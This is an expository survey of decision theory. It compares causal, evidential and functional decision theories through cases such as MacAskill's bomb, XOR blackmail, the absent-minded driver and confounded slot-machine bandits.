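Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to town only if she truthfully promises to pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing. Many people think she should pay but would take both transparent boxes, although the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from the vivid details or from a sense of owing the driver something.

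Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) accept that its reasoning leads to some odd conclusions. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that the agent will pay, and wrongly predicts this of an agent who would refuse with probability e. Under FDT, an agent who has received the blackmail letter compares a certain loss of $1,000 if she is someone who pays with an expected loss of $1,000,000 × e if she is someone who refuses. She therefore refuses whenever e is below 0.1%, even though she can see that the program is running.

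William MacAskill gave an extreme example of this in 2019. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs her $100. The left-hand box is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected her to take the right-hand box. FDT recommends the left-hand box unless she values her life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars, because if f returned "left" on seeing the bomb, there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong, because an agent who knows exactly what each option will give her should take the better one.

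Schwarz made a similar objection in 2018. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although he already exists and refusing would only make his life better.

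Defenders reply that these examples pick out the rare cases in which a good policy turns out badly. Someone who would take the left-hand box almost never finds a bomb in it, and saves $100 whenever there isn't one. That is a good argument for *being* such a person, if one could choose in advance. Critics say it gives someone who is already looking at the bomb no reason to take that box and burn to death.

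In the framework of MacDermott and colleagues, these objections threaten only the updateless part of FDT. An agent who follows updateful FDT takes account of the bomb before she compares her options, so she pays the $100. For the same reason, the man in Schwarz's example can take his own existence as settled. Someone who finds the objections convincing can still take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and cooperate with her copy, but she can't justify these choices by saying that she should always act as she would have committed herself to act.

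### When do two processes compute the same function?

Any theory with logical links needs to specify which processes they connect. Yudkowsky and Soares don't require the processes to be physically alike. Two calculators with different designs can be linked, and so can an agent and a predictor that contains an accurate model of the agent.

MacAskill argued that there is often no fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagined a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means what it means here, the machine works out the sum and returns its negative. But if people there use the sign for positive numbers, it computes the same function as ours. Nothing inside the machine determines which function it computes.

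FDT's defenders can answer that we don't need to settle whether the two calculators compute the same function. When ours shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the foreign one shows -7336. Both displays depend on the sum on either interpretation, so we can draw arrows from the sum to both and give each display its own rule. The same method works for a copy that always does the opposite of what the agent does.

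This answer relies on whether one thing would change if another did, because matching outputs alone don't establish a link. A card with "one box" printed on it matches an agent who takes one box, but it would still read "one box" if she took both. To distinguish a copy of the agent from a card, we have to know what each would output if her reasoning had a different result.

MacAskill also objected that FDT gives too much weight to small differences. Suppose a gene causes people to take one box and also, by some mechanical process, causes the million to be in the opaque box. This is like the lesion case, so an agent following FDT takes both boxes. If instead a person reads the gene and puts in the money, MacAskill thought a supporter of FDT would presumably switch to one box, since there is now a predictor. He thought this switch would be arbitrary.

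A supporter need not switch, because someone who only reads a gene isn't modeling the agent's reasoning. The mixed cases are also manageable. Suppose the predictor works through her reasoning with probability w and otherwise goes by the gene. Setting f(x) to "one box" then raises the chance of the million by w, so she should take one box when

1,000,000w > 1,000

or w > 0.001. The advantage of taking one box grows smoothly with w. But this calculation assumes that each prediction clearly comes from one method or the other. It doesn't help with a predictor who has a rough idea of how people like her argue, because it is unclear what probability to give to the claim that this person is modeling f.

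The problem matters beyond thought experiments, because Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to people who are not copies. In one of their examples, voting costs each of ten people $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. They claim that group members who follow FDT will vote because they know the others will reason in the same way. But ten real people have different beliefs, so their inputs to FDT differ even if they all accept it. FDT leaves open whether each of them should treat the other nine votes as depending on her own reasoning. Benjamin Levinstein and Soares, who presented FDT to philosophers in 2020, acknowledged that a complete version would need an account of when algorithms are similar.

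### Supposing that an algorithm returns something else

If f(x) is "one box", that is a mathematical truth, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent has to suppose something impossible, that f(x) is "both boxes". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*, and they disagree about when one is true.

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a program must choose between a $1 bill and a $100 bill, and it can prove from its own code that it will take the $1. It can then also prove "if I take the $100, I will lose everything", because such a conditional counts as true whenever its first part is false. If it relied on such conditionals, it would take the $1. So the program needs a way to suppose something it can prove false without everything following from it.

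Yudkowsky and Soares first formulate FDT using an operator that updates the agent's probabilities on the supposition that a logical sentence is true, but they say it isn't clear how to define such an operator. Their working version assumes a graph that already shows which variables depend on f(x), and applies Pearl's operation to it. This gives definite answers in every case above, but only because someone drew the arrows by hand.

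The direction of an arrow is also harder to justify between mathematical facts than between physical ones. Suppose a second program, g, uses a different method from f, and someone has proved that the two programs always return the same result. If the agent supposes that f(x) is different, should she suppose that g(x) is different too, or that the theorem is false? With two physical variables, an experimenter could set one and see whether the other changed, but nobody can set f(x) to a value it doesn't have.

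The agent could instead ask what would happen if she used a different function, which involves no contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares considered this and found that it doesn't help, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modeled the function she actually uses. To connect the prediction with her choice, she would have to imagine that everyone who modeled her real function had predicted the other function's outputs. This again means supposing that her real function has outputs it doesn't have.

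They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. People are also fairly good at thinking about how others' predictions of them depend on what they do. The comparison with mathematicians is fair for an agent who is still deliberating, since she doesn't yet know what f(x) is. It is weaker for an agent who has worked out the answer and wants to know what the alternative would have brought, because a mathematician who has proved a theorem doesn't usually ask what would happen if it were false.

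Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT also asks a deterministic agent to imagine doing something she can't do. But the causal supposition contradicts only facts about the physical world. We can consistently describe a world in which her hand moves differently, and Pearl's theory explains how to find out by experiment what else would change.

MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about how an agent could learn the graph. A researcher could learn the effects of a physical intervention on a decision rule by assigning rules at random to many similar agents and recording the results, as long as the predictor looked at the agents after the assignment. No known experiment does the same for logical interventions, so MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent following FDT could learn what she needs to know.

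They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it conditions on the agent's rule instead of intervening on it and so needs only correlations. As the table shows, it recommends the same actions as FDT in cases with predictors and copies, and it seems to differ only in cases whose definition philosophers question, such as the smoking lesion. But if the lesion influences the agent's rule, having a rule of smoking is evidence of the lesion, and conditioning on the rule leads the agent to abstain. The substitute therefore avoids logical interventions but loses the protection against confounding that these graphs were meant to preserve.

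## Under what conditions do the two theories give the same advice?

As Christiano argued, EDT and CDT agree in ordinary cases if the agent accounts for everything that influences her decision. They can disagree if something she can't observe influences her act, or if a copy's act or a predictor's prediction matches it. Several authors have looked for weaker conditions that still guarantee agreement.

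### Demski's argument

In 2017 Demski began to question why he thought decision theory needed causality. According to his summary of the resulting series, *CDT=EDT?*, he rejected all the arguments that had persuaded him to favor CDT. He then argued that the two theories are the same in the cases that should interest us most.

Demski thought that people often compare the theories unfairly. They give the causal agent a graph and the evidential agent a set of probabilities, without checking that the two are compatible. He instead gave both agents the same Bayesian network, which is a graph together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The causal agent treats the arrows as causal, and the evidential agent uses only the probabilities.

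He then makes four assumptions:

- The agent picks a mixed strategy, which gives each act a probability, and a random device selects the act. She gives an act more than a minimum probability ε only if no other act has a higher expected utility under her theory.
- Every act has at least probability ε, so she can always condition on it.
- Her choice is ratifiable, in the sense that she evaluates the acts already knowing which strategy she will use.
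- The strategy is the only direct cause of the act. Nothing in her surroundings is correlated with the random device, except through its effects.

The graph is then

Hidden cause → Strategy → Act → Outcome, and Hidden cause → Outcome

The strategy screens off the act from the hidden cause. If d is her strategy and a is an act, it follows that

P(outcome | a, d) = P(outcome | do(a), d)

The two theories now assign the same expected utility to every act. Since their other assumptions are also the same, they permit the same strategies.

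In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor knows the agent's strategy but can't foresee the random device's result, and puts the million in the opaque box if her strategy favors one box. Let ε be 1%. If the agent knows that her strategy is to take one box 99% of the time, she is certain that the million is there, whichever act the device selects. Taking both boxes would then give her $1,000 more, even under EDT, so her strategy violates the first assumption. The only strategy that satisfies it is to take both boxes 99% of the time. For a similar reason, she defects against a copy of herself that uses a separate random device.

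This result depends on the agent comparing acts. If an evidential agent compared *strategies*, she would value taking one box 99% of the time at $1,000,010 and taking both 99% of the time at $990, and the theories would disagree again. Demski acknowledges this, but replies that an agent who already knows her strategy gives all other strategies probability zero, so she can't condition on them. He also admits that someone who likes EDT's usual advice could treat the proof as a reason to reject ratifiability.

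The agent's self-knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. Demski shows that if she knows the probability of each of her acts to within a small proportion, her act can be only weak evidence about anything upstream of it. In Newcomb's problem, the evidence has to be very weak for her to take both boxes, because the million is much larger than the $1,000. If she thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, she has to know these probabilities to within about 0.1% for the proof to guarantee that she will take both.

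The theories can still disagree if someone can predict the random device. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes both. If Death can foresee a coin toss, Joyce's causal agent still randomizes between Damascus and Aleppo, while an evidential agent sees no reason to. Demski proposed a "law of logical causality" to restore agreement. Under this law, an agent who knows her own strategy must treat an event as an effect of her act if learning about the event would still change her probability for that act. A causal agent who obeyed the law would take one box when facing a perfect predictor.

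### XOR blackmail

Demski became less confident after considering XOR blackmail, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A blackmailer who can predict her perfectly finds out whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she will pay. The letter explains all this, and she knows that it is honest. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".)

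Suppose the chance of termites is 1%:

| | Agents who would pay | Agents who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites (1%) | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000,000 |
| No termites (99%) | Letter, lose $1,000 | No letter, lose nothing |
| Average loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

An agent who has received the letter knows that she has termites if she refuses and doesn't if she pays. Under EDT she compares a $1,000 loss with a $1,000,000 loss, and pays. She still pays if the blackmailer predicts her correctly only 99% of the time, because her chance of termites is then 50% if she refuses and about 0.01% if she pays.

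But paying does not affect whether the agent has termites, so under CDT she refuses. In the table, those who pay have termites just as often as those who refuse, and they lose more money on average.

FDT also recommends refusing, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it gives a different account of what would have happened if the agent had paid. Suppose an agent with termites refuses. Under CDT, she would say that if she had paid, the blackmailer would have been wrong about her, although he never is. Under FDT, she would say that he would not have sent the letter and she would have had termites anyway.

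Soares and Fallenstein earlier described a similar case in which an AI system that trades stocks pays $100 million to a researcher who can read its source code. The message it receives is evidence of a scandal only if it refuses to pay.

Knowing her own decision doesn't help an evidential agent here. Even if she is sure that she will pay, she still believes that refusing would go with termites, so paying is ratifiable. The letter creates this correlation because it depends on both the termites and the act:

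Act → Prediction → Letter ← Termites

The first arrow stands for perfect foresight. The act and the termites are independent until she sees the letter, but after that she can infer either one from the other. This holds even when her random device selects the act, so Demski's fourth assumption fails.

Demski had expected to dismiss such failures as unfair to the agent, because she can't learn what her random choices cause if they are predicted, but XOR blackmail didn't seem unfair to him. An agent who received many of these letters and sometimes refused at random would find termites every time she refused and never when she paid. She would conclude that paying keeps termites away. Demski's intuition was that this is false, but he wrote that he didn't know where the intuition came from or whether to trust it. He accepted the case as a counterexample to the spirit of his argument, though not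 to the theorem. In a comment on Demski's *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017), Daniel Kokotajlo also doubted that giving every act a small chance was a satisfactory way to make conditional probabilities well defined.

### Egan's cases and conditional CDT

Demski's assumptions make EDT behave like CDT. Philosophers unhappy with CDT have instead tried to make it behave more like EDT, often because of a 2007 paper by Egan. Egan constructs cases by changing the payoffs in a Newcomb problem so that an act does badly in exactly the state it is evidence for.

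The psychopath button is one of these cases. With the figures used earlier, pressing has a value of 8.9 under CDT, which recommends it, but -100 under EDT, because only a psychopath would press. In another of Egan's cases, a woman who is a good shot is thinking of shooting her rival. She knows of a brain lesion that makes people attempt murder and also spoils their aim. If she doubts that she has the lesion, CDT recommends shooting, although anyone who shoots will probably miss.

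Joyce responds that a causal agent should update on her own inclinations. As she leans toward pressing the button, she becomes more confident that she is a psychopath, and once that confidence reaches 10/110, or about 9%, pressing no longer looks better than not pressing. This leaves her undecided, whereas many people think she should not press.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed a different solution in 2011, which Mohajeri calls conditional causal decision theory. It weights each outcome by the probability, given that the agent does the act, that the act causes or contributes to that outcome:

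EU(A) = Σ P(A causes O | A) · U(O)

The condition "given A" is meant to produce the advice not to press the button, and the word "causes" is meant to permit smoking in the lesion case.

Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that the causal part of the formula has no effect. His example uses these values for a smoker:

| | Cancer and a short life | No cancer and a long life |
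|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | 11 |
| Quit | 0 | 10 |

Smokers have a 60% chance of cancer and quitters have a 20% chance. If smoking causes cancer, smoking is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so quitting is the better choice.

Now suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The outcome worth 1 is "a short life with the pleasure of smoking". Smoking doesn't shorten her life, but it causes the pleasure, so it contributes to that outcome whenever the outcome occurs. The weights are again 0.6 and 0.4 and the totals 5 and 8, so she quits, as she would under EDT.

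Edgington had reached the opposite result by asking only whether smoking causes the short life. Since it doesn't, she gave the short life weight 0 and the long life weight 1, which makes smoking worth 11. Mohajeri objects that asking instead whether smoking causes the *long* life would give the long life weight 0 and make smoking worth 1. According to Mohajeri, Edgington told him by email that her calculation was not a proper way of averaging, though she hoped there was one.

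His general proof has three premises:

- If an act causes an outcome and the agent does the act, the outcome happens. So P(A causes O | A) can't be higher than P(O | A).
- If an act causes part of a compound outcome, and the whole outcome happens, the act has contributed to the whole. So if every outcome includes some effect of the act, P(A causes O | A) can't be lower than P(O | A).
- Describing outcomes in more detail doesn't change an act's value if the agent doesn't care about the details. So we can always add some small effect of the act to each outcome.

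The two probabilities are therefore equal, and Edgington's formula becomes Jeffrey's.

A defender of Edgington's theory would probably reject the second premise, because it treats someone who lights a cigarette as contributing to "a short life with pleasure" when she contributes only to the pleasure. But Mohajeri has another argument that needs only the first premise. The evidential weights add up to 1, so if any of Edgington's weights is lower than the corresponding evidential one, Edgington's weights add up to less than 1, and the formula no longer gives an average of the outcomes' values.

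This argument doesn't affect ordinary CDT, whose weights don't depend on the act, but it suggests why modifying CDT in this way is difficult. Lewis's rule averages U(K and A) over hypotheses K about what depends on what, weighted by P(K). Replacing P(K) with P(K | A) to deal with the button gives exactly the evidential expected utility. A theory that rejects pressing but permits smoking has to use some of the evidence an act provides and ignore the rest, but conditioning every weight on the act uses all of it.

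### Decisions made in sequence

So far, the agent has made only one choice. If she makes several, we have to say what each choice is evidence for, and EDT can answer in more than one way. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent who acts, observes the result and acts again, while a hidden state of the world may influence both what she does and what she observes. They distinguish two versions of EDT:

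- Under action-evidential theory, she conditions on her next act.
- Under policy-evidential theory, she conditions on everything she plans to do from now on.

CDT doesn't divide in this way. Intervening on a future act provides no evidence about the hidden state, so intervening on the whole plan gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone.

In their example, a parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected. A doctor can cure her, but treatment lowers her utility by 4, while untreated illness lowers it by 10. If she doesn't see the doctor, she will meet a kitten with probability 0.2 if she is infected and 1 if she is not. Petting it raises her utility by 1, but 80% of infected people would pet it, compared with only 20% of healthy people. Under either version of EDT, she would not pet the kitten.

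| Theory | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of seeing the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | -4.3 | -4 | See the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | -3.5 | -4 | Skip the doctor |
| Causal | -4.4 | -4 | See the doctor |

The policy-evidential agent is reassured that she wouldn't pet a kitten if she met one, but the action-evidential agent doesn't count that as evidence until she meets a kitten.

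The figure of -3.5 depends on the model's requirement that an agent act at every step. An agent who meets no kitten performs a dummy act, which has a 50% chance of matching her plan. Without the dummy act, the value of skipping the doctor falls to -5.1 and both evidential agents get treated, because an infected person usually meets no kitten and so cannot break the plan. If we instead treat "would not pet a kitten" as a trait that 20% of infected people and 80% of healthy people have, skipping is worth -2 and the disagreement returns. Policy-evidential theory therefore needs a clear account of what it means to have a policy for situations that never arise.

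Everitt and colleagues also show exactly where CDT and action-evidential theory differ. Leaving out the agent's past observations, and writing s for the hidden state and e for what she observes next, the two predictions are

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(s) · P(e | s, a)

P(e | a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

If only one hidden state is possible, its probability is 1 in both formulas, so the two theories give the same advice. Policy-evidential theory may still give different advice, because a future act can be evidence about how chance events will turn out.

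This condition may be too easy to meet. A modeler can remove the hidden state from any problem by treating the uncertainty about it as pure chance. In the original smoking lesion case, she could leave out the lesion and record only that smokers get cancer 45.5% of the time and abstainers 6.2%. EDT's advice would stay the same, but a causal agent using this model would now abstain. Everitt and colleagues say there is no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. So a causal agent with the wrong model can agree with an evidential agent because both have mistaken a correlation for an effect.

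When hidden states matter, sequences of choices produce new disagreements. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Under either version of EDT, she would take both boxes after looking. An action-evidential agent values that plan at $501,000, but a policy-evidential agent values it at only $11,000, because she counts her plan to take both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty. Both expect $990,000 from taking one box without looking, so both refuse to look, even though looking is free. A causal agent expects $501,000 either way, so she is indifferent to looking.

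### The absent-minded driver

An agent can also be linked to herself at another time. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver planning his drive home from a bar. The highway has two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a bad neighborhood, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1.

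He can't plan to take only the second exit, because he won't know which one he is at. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But he can do better by randomizing. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 - p) + p² = 4p - 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Suppose he planned to continue at every exit. When he reaches one, he thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the second, so exiting seems to be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he would get from continuing. As Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) emphasize, he wants to abandon his plan although he has learned nothing new and his preferences haven't changed. Battigalli (1997) describes this more generally as a failure of time consistency, since someone may abandon even the plan that was best in advance.

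Whether the driver keeps to the best plan depends on his decision theory and on how he estimates which exit he is at. There are two main rules for this estimate:

- Under *generalized thirding*, his confidence that he is at an exit is proportional to how many times he should expect to be there.
- Under *generalized double halving*, arriving at an exit doesn't change his confidence in any possible journey that includes one. He then divides his confidence in each journey equally among the exits on it.

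The names "thirder" and "halver" come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each awakening. Thirders think that when she wakes, she should put the chance of heads at 1/3, and halvers think she should put it at 1/2.

Suppose a driver plans to continue with probability 2/3. He is sure to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so by thirding he is 60% confident that he is at the first. Because he follows CDT, he holds fixed what he does at the other exit.

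- Exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing from the first exit is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and continuing from the second is worth 1. On average, continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to change his plan.

A driver who follows EDT treats his choice as settling what he does at both exits. If he uses double halving, reaching an exit doesn't change his confidence in each journey, because every journey includes the first exit. He therefore maximizes 4p - 3p², as he did in the bar, and again chooses 2/3.

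The other two combinations give worse results. An evidential thirder counts every journey that passes two exits twice, and so maximizes (8p - 6p²)/(1 + p). A causal halver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 is too confident that he is at the first exit, and wants to continue for certain. The only plan he can keep to is a little more cautious about exiting than the best one:

| Theory | Rule for beliefs | Chance of continuing | Payoff expected in advance |
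|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thirding | 66.7% | 1.333 |
| EDT | Double halving | 66.7% | 1.333 |
| EDT | Thirding | 52.8% | 1.275 |
| CDT | Double halving | 74.3% | 1.316 |

The first pair's success doesn't depend on these payoffs. If the driver raises p slightly, he becomes more likely to continue at each exit. Continuing instead of exiting gains him 4 - 3p at the first exit, which he always reaches, and loses him 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p. Weighting these by his chance of reaching each exit gives 4 - 3p - 3p = 4 - 6p, which is also the slope of V(p). A causal thirder weights the exits in the same proportions, 1 to p, so he wants to make a small change to his plan only if it would have looked good in advance. No small change to the best plan would have, so he has no reason to depart from it.

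Oesterheld, Conitzer and others found in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) that the two pairs endorse exactly the same strategies if the agent never faces two situations she can't tell apart in one run of a game. In that case there is no second act for her current choice to be linked to.

A causal thirder may also endorse a bad plan when she can face the same situation twice. Suppose an agent chooses left or right on two occasions that she can't tell apart. She gets 3 if she goes left both times, 1 if she goes right both times and 0 otherwise. If a causal thirder plans to go right, she sees that switching to left now would create a mismatch and get her 0, so she keeps to the plan and gets 1. An evidential halver considers changing both choices together, and goes left. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that the causal calculation is only a first-order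 approximation, which can be unreasonable for large changes of strategy. These games always have a plan that CDT endorses, but it may not be the best one.

EDT with halving can also go wrong if the agent thinks her choices are linked across situations that she *can* tell apart. Conitzer gives an example in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). The following game has the same totals as his, and its three states are equally likely. Beauty wakes once in a red room in the first state and once in a blue room in the second, and in both states choosing left pays 3. In the third state, she wakes once in each room, and choosing right pays 2 each time. In advance, always choosing left is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2 and always choosing right is worth 1/3 × 4 = 1.33. But when she wakes in the red room, a halver thinks the first and third states are equally likely. If she expects to choose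 the same way in the blue room, left is worth 1.5 and right is worth 2, so she chooses right. To follow the best plan, the halver therefore has to treat her choice in the other room as fixed, however similar her reasoning there would be.

Similar reasoning can lead a causal agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) investigates when suitable beliefs about where one is can bring CDT into line with the best advance policy. Suppose the predictor works by running an exact simulation of the agent, and she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million. If s is her confidence that she is the simulation, and she cares about the real agent's money either way, she should take one box when

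1,000,000s > 1,000(1 - s)

or when s is above about 0.1%. A thirder who knows that there is one simulation puts s at 50%. But this doesn't help with a predictor who reasons about her without running anything that could have her experiences. It also doesn't make her cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if she and her copy each care only about their own payoff, since the driver's two selves want the same thing.

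### Agreement on what?

These results don't all have the theories agreeing on the same advice:

| Result | What it assumes | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski | The agent knows her strategy, and nobody can foresee her random device | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Mohajeri | Causing part of an outcome counts as contributing to all of it | One box | Abstain |
| Everitt and colleagues | There is only one possible hidden state | One box | Abstain |
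| Imperfect recall | The predictor runs a copy that shares the agent's goals | One box | Not covered |

Demski assumes that no predictor can foresee the act itself, which removes the link that leads an evidential agent to take one box. Everitt and colleagues' condition keeps the correlation but removes the hidden cause from the model, so a causal agent has nothing to correct for. Mohajeri's result applies to a revised version of CDT that most causal theorists don't hold.

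The work on imperfect recall leaves out confounding. In these games, chance events have fixed probabilities and the player is free to adopt any strategy, so nothing like a lesion can influence her choice of strategy. If we add a lesion, a causal thirder will smoke, because the lesion doesn't run a copy of her. She will still take one box from a predictor who simulates her. Many people favor this mixed verdict. An evidential halver who can't detect the lesion's influence will abstain, so the two theories disagree again.

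## Which rule earns more when agents follow it?

When two decision theories disagree, one way to choose between them is to compare how well their followers do. In the smoking lesion case, causal agents do slightly better. If all 1,000 people in the original example follow CDT, they all smoke, and their average utility is -178. If they all follow EDT and take the frequencies in the smoking table as their own probabilities, they all abstain, but just as many get cancer and their average utility is -188.

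These evidential agents would also remove the evidence for their own policy, as Demski noted when he called the case badly posed. The LessWrong contributor who blamed selection bias for the misuse of raw frequencies had already used this point in 2013 to argue that a more careful evidential agent would smoke. If the agents counted only each other as relevant cases, they would find no connection between smoking and the lesion, and so no reason to abstain.

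The contributor later withdrew the argument, which seems to excuse too much. A critic on the same forum observed that everything we know about falling off cliffs might come from drunk people who weren't following EDT. An agent who follows EDT still shouldn't conclude that jumping is safe for her.

The correlation may also persist if the lesion can override people's decisions. Suppose all 1,000 people decide not to smoke, but 5% of those with the lesion and 1% of those without it light a cigarette anyway. Ten of the 18 smokers then have the lesion, and smokers have a cancer risk of about 50%. An agent who can't tell such a lapse from a decision still has evidence against smoking.

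### Gamblers who should distrust their instincts

The causal smokers do well because they know nothing about themselves that bears on their risk. When an agent does know such a fact, the average effect of an act can mislead her, even if it comes from a perfect randomized experiment.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, show this with an imaginary casino. (A "bandit" problem is one in which an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines, or other options, with unknown payouts.) The casino's owners have discovered that two factors together predict which of two machines a gambler will play: whether she is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The gamblers don't know this. The owners install machines that detect both factors and set their payouts accordingly:

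| | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays | Gambler is drawn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights steady | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, lights blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights steady | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

The four situations are equally common. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors pay random gamblers to play a randomly chosen machine. They find that each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time. But gamblers who choose for themselves win only 15% of the time on either machine.

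A gambler could use these figures in three ways:

| Rule | What she concludes | How often she wins |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the observed rates | Both machines pay 15%, so she plays the one she likes | 15% |
| Follow the experimental rates | Both machines pay 30%, so she tosses a coin | 30% |
| Treat her inclination as evidence, then intervene | The other machine pays more, so she plays that | 45% |

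A gambler who is drawn to machine 1 is either sober with the lights steady or drunk with the lights blinking. In these two situations, machine 1 pays 10% and 20%, an average of 15%, while machine 2 pays 50% and 40%, which is where the average of 45% comes from. The inspectors' figure of 30% for machine 2 is correct, but it also includes gamblers who are drawn to machine 2, and she knows that she is drawn to machine 1.

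She can work this out without seeing the casino's payout table. Half of all gamblers are drawn to each machine, and those drawn to machine 2 win on it 15% of the time. If q is the rate at which it would pay the others, the inspectors' result implies

0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.30

so q is 0.45. This calculation needs both the inspectors' results and the observations of gamblers choosing for themselves. With more than two machines it no longer works in general. Researchers can instead ask each gambler which machine she is about to play, and then assign her a machine at random.

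In symbols, the third rule tells her to choose the act a with the highest

P(win | do(a), she is drawn to x)

where x is the machine she is drawn to. Bareinboim and colleagues call this the "regret decision criterion". Here it does as well as any rule could, because in all four situations the better machine is the one she isn't drawn to.

Standard learning programs estimate only the experimental rates, and in this casino they did no better than a coin toss. They lose about 150 more games in every 1,000 than agents following the third rule, however long they play. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the improved program avoids this by keeping a separate estimate for each combination of inclination and machine. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) treats the inclination as an input to the agent's policy and extends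 the method to series of decisions, as does *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The same thing could happen in medicine. A randomized trial might find that two drugs are equally good on average, although doctors who follow their hunches tend to pick the worse one for each patient. A doctor who read only the trial would see no reason to prefer either drug. If she also compared the trial's results with those of ordinary practice, she would learn to go against her hunches.

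None of this favors CDT over EDT, since under both theories an agent should take account of what she knows, including her own inclinations. A causal gambler who does so will switch machines, and so will an evidential gambler if she has a sensible estimate of how often people win when they go against their instincts. She can't get that estimate just by watching the casino floor, because nobody there goes against their instincts. In the tickle defense, an agent's knowledge of her craving removed a misleading correlation, whereas here she can learn from her inclination which machine is better.

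The rule requires her to recognize her original inclination. Suppose she is drawn to machine 1 but has already resolved to switch. If she mistakes that resolution for her original inclination, she will switch back to machine 1 and win only 15% of the time.

### Enforcing one theory on everyone

Decision theorists often claim that one theory does better than another without defining what doing better means. Sjölander proposes a definition. Imagine an official who can make everyone in a population follow decision theory d, perhaps by teaching it in schools. The theory's score is the average utility that would result:

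E(U | do(everyone follows d))

Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as high as EDT under two assumptions:

- Each agent has a correct model of whatever her theory tells her to maximize.
- The theory affects people's utility only through the acts they choose.

If everyone who follows a theory has the same correct figures for the population, they all choose the same act, so the theory's score is the average utility that would result if everyone did that act. CDT recommends the act for which this average is highest, so no other theory that gives everyone the same advice can beat it.

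A theory that recommends different acts to different people can earn more than CDT. Under Sjölander's "personal decision theory", each agent chooses the act that would be best for her, whatever its average effect. Suppose that smoking would be better for 60% of people and abstaining for the other 40%, and that the better act gives each person a utility of 1 and the worse one 0. Everyone smokes under CDT, for an average utility of 0.6, whereas everyone gets 1 under the personal theory. Sjölander proves that no theory can score higher under the same assumptions.

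This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a correct personal model requires an agent to know exactly what each act would give her, and nobody could outperform an agent who knew that. In the casino, she would have to know which machine was about to pay out. If the two machines pay out independently, at least one would do so 53.5% of the time, compared with the 45% she can get by using her inclination.

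The personal theory may also not be new. Causal theorists usually let an agent use everything she knows about her own case, so the 40% could abstain under CDT if they knew they belonged to that group. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understand CDT this way, but has found no clear statement of this view.

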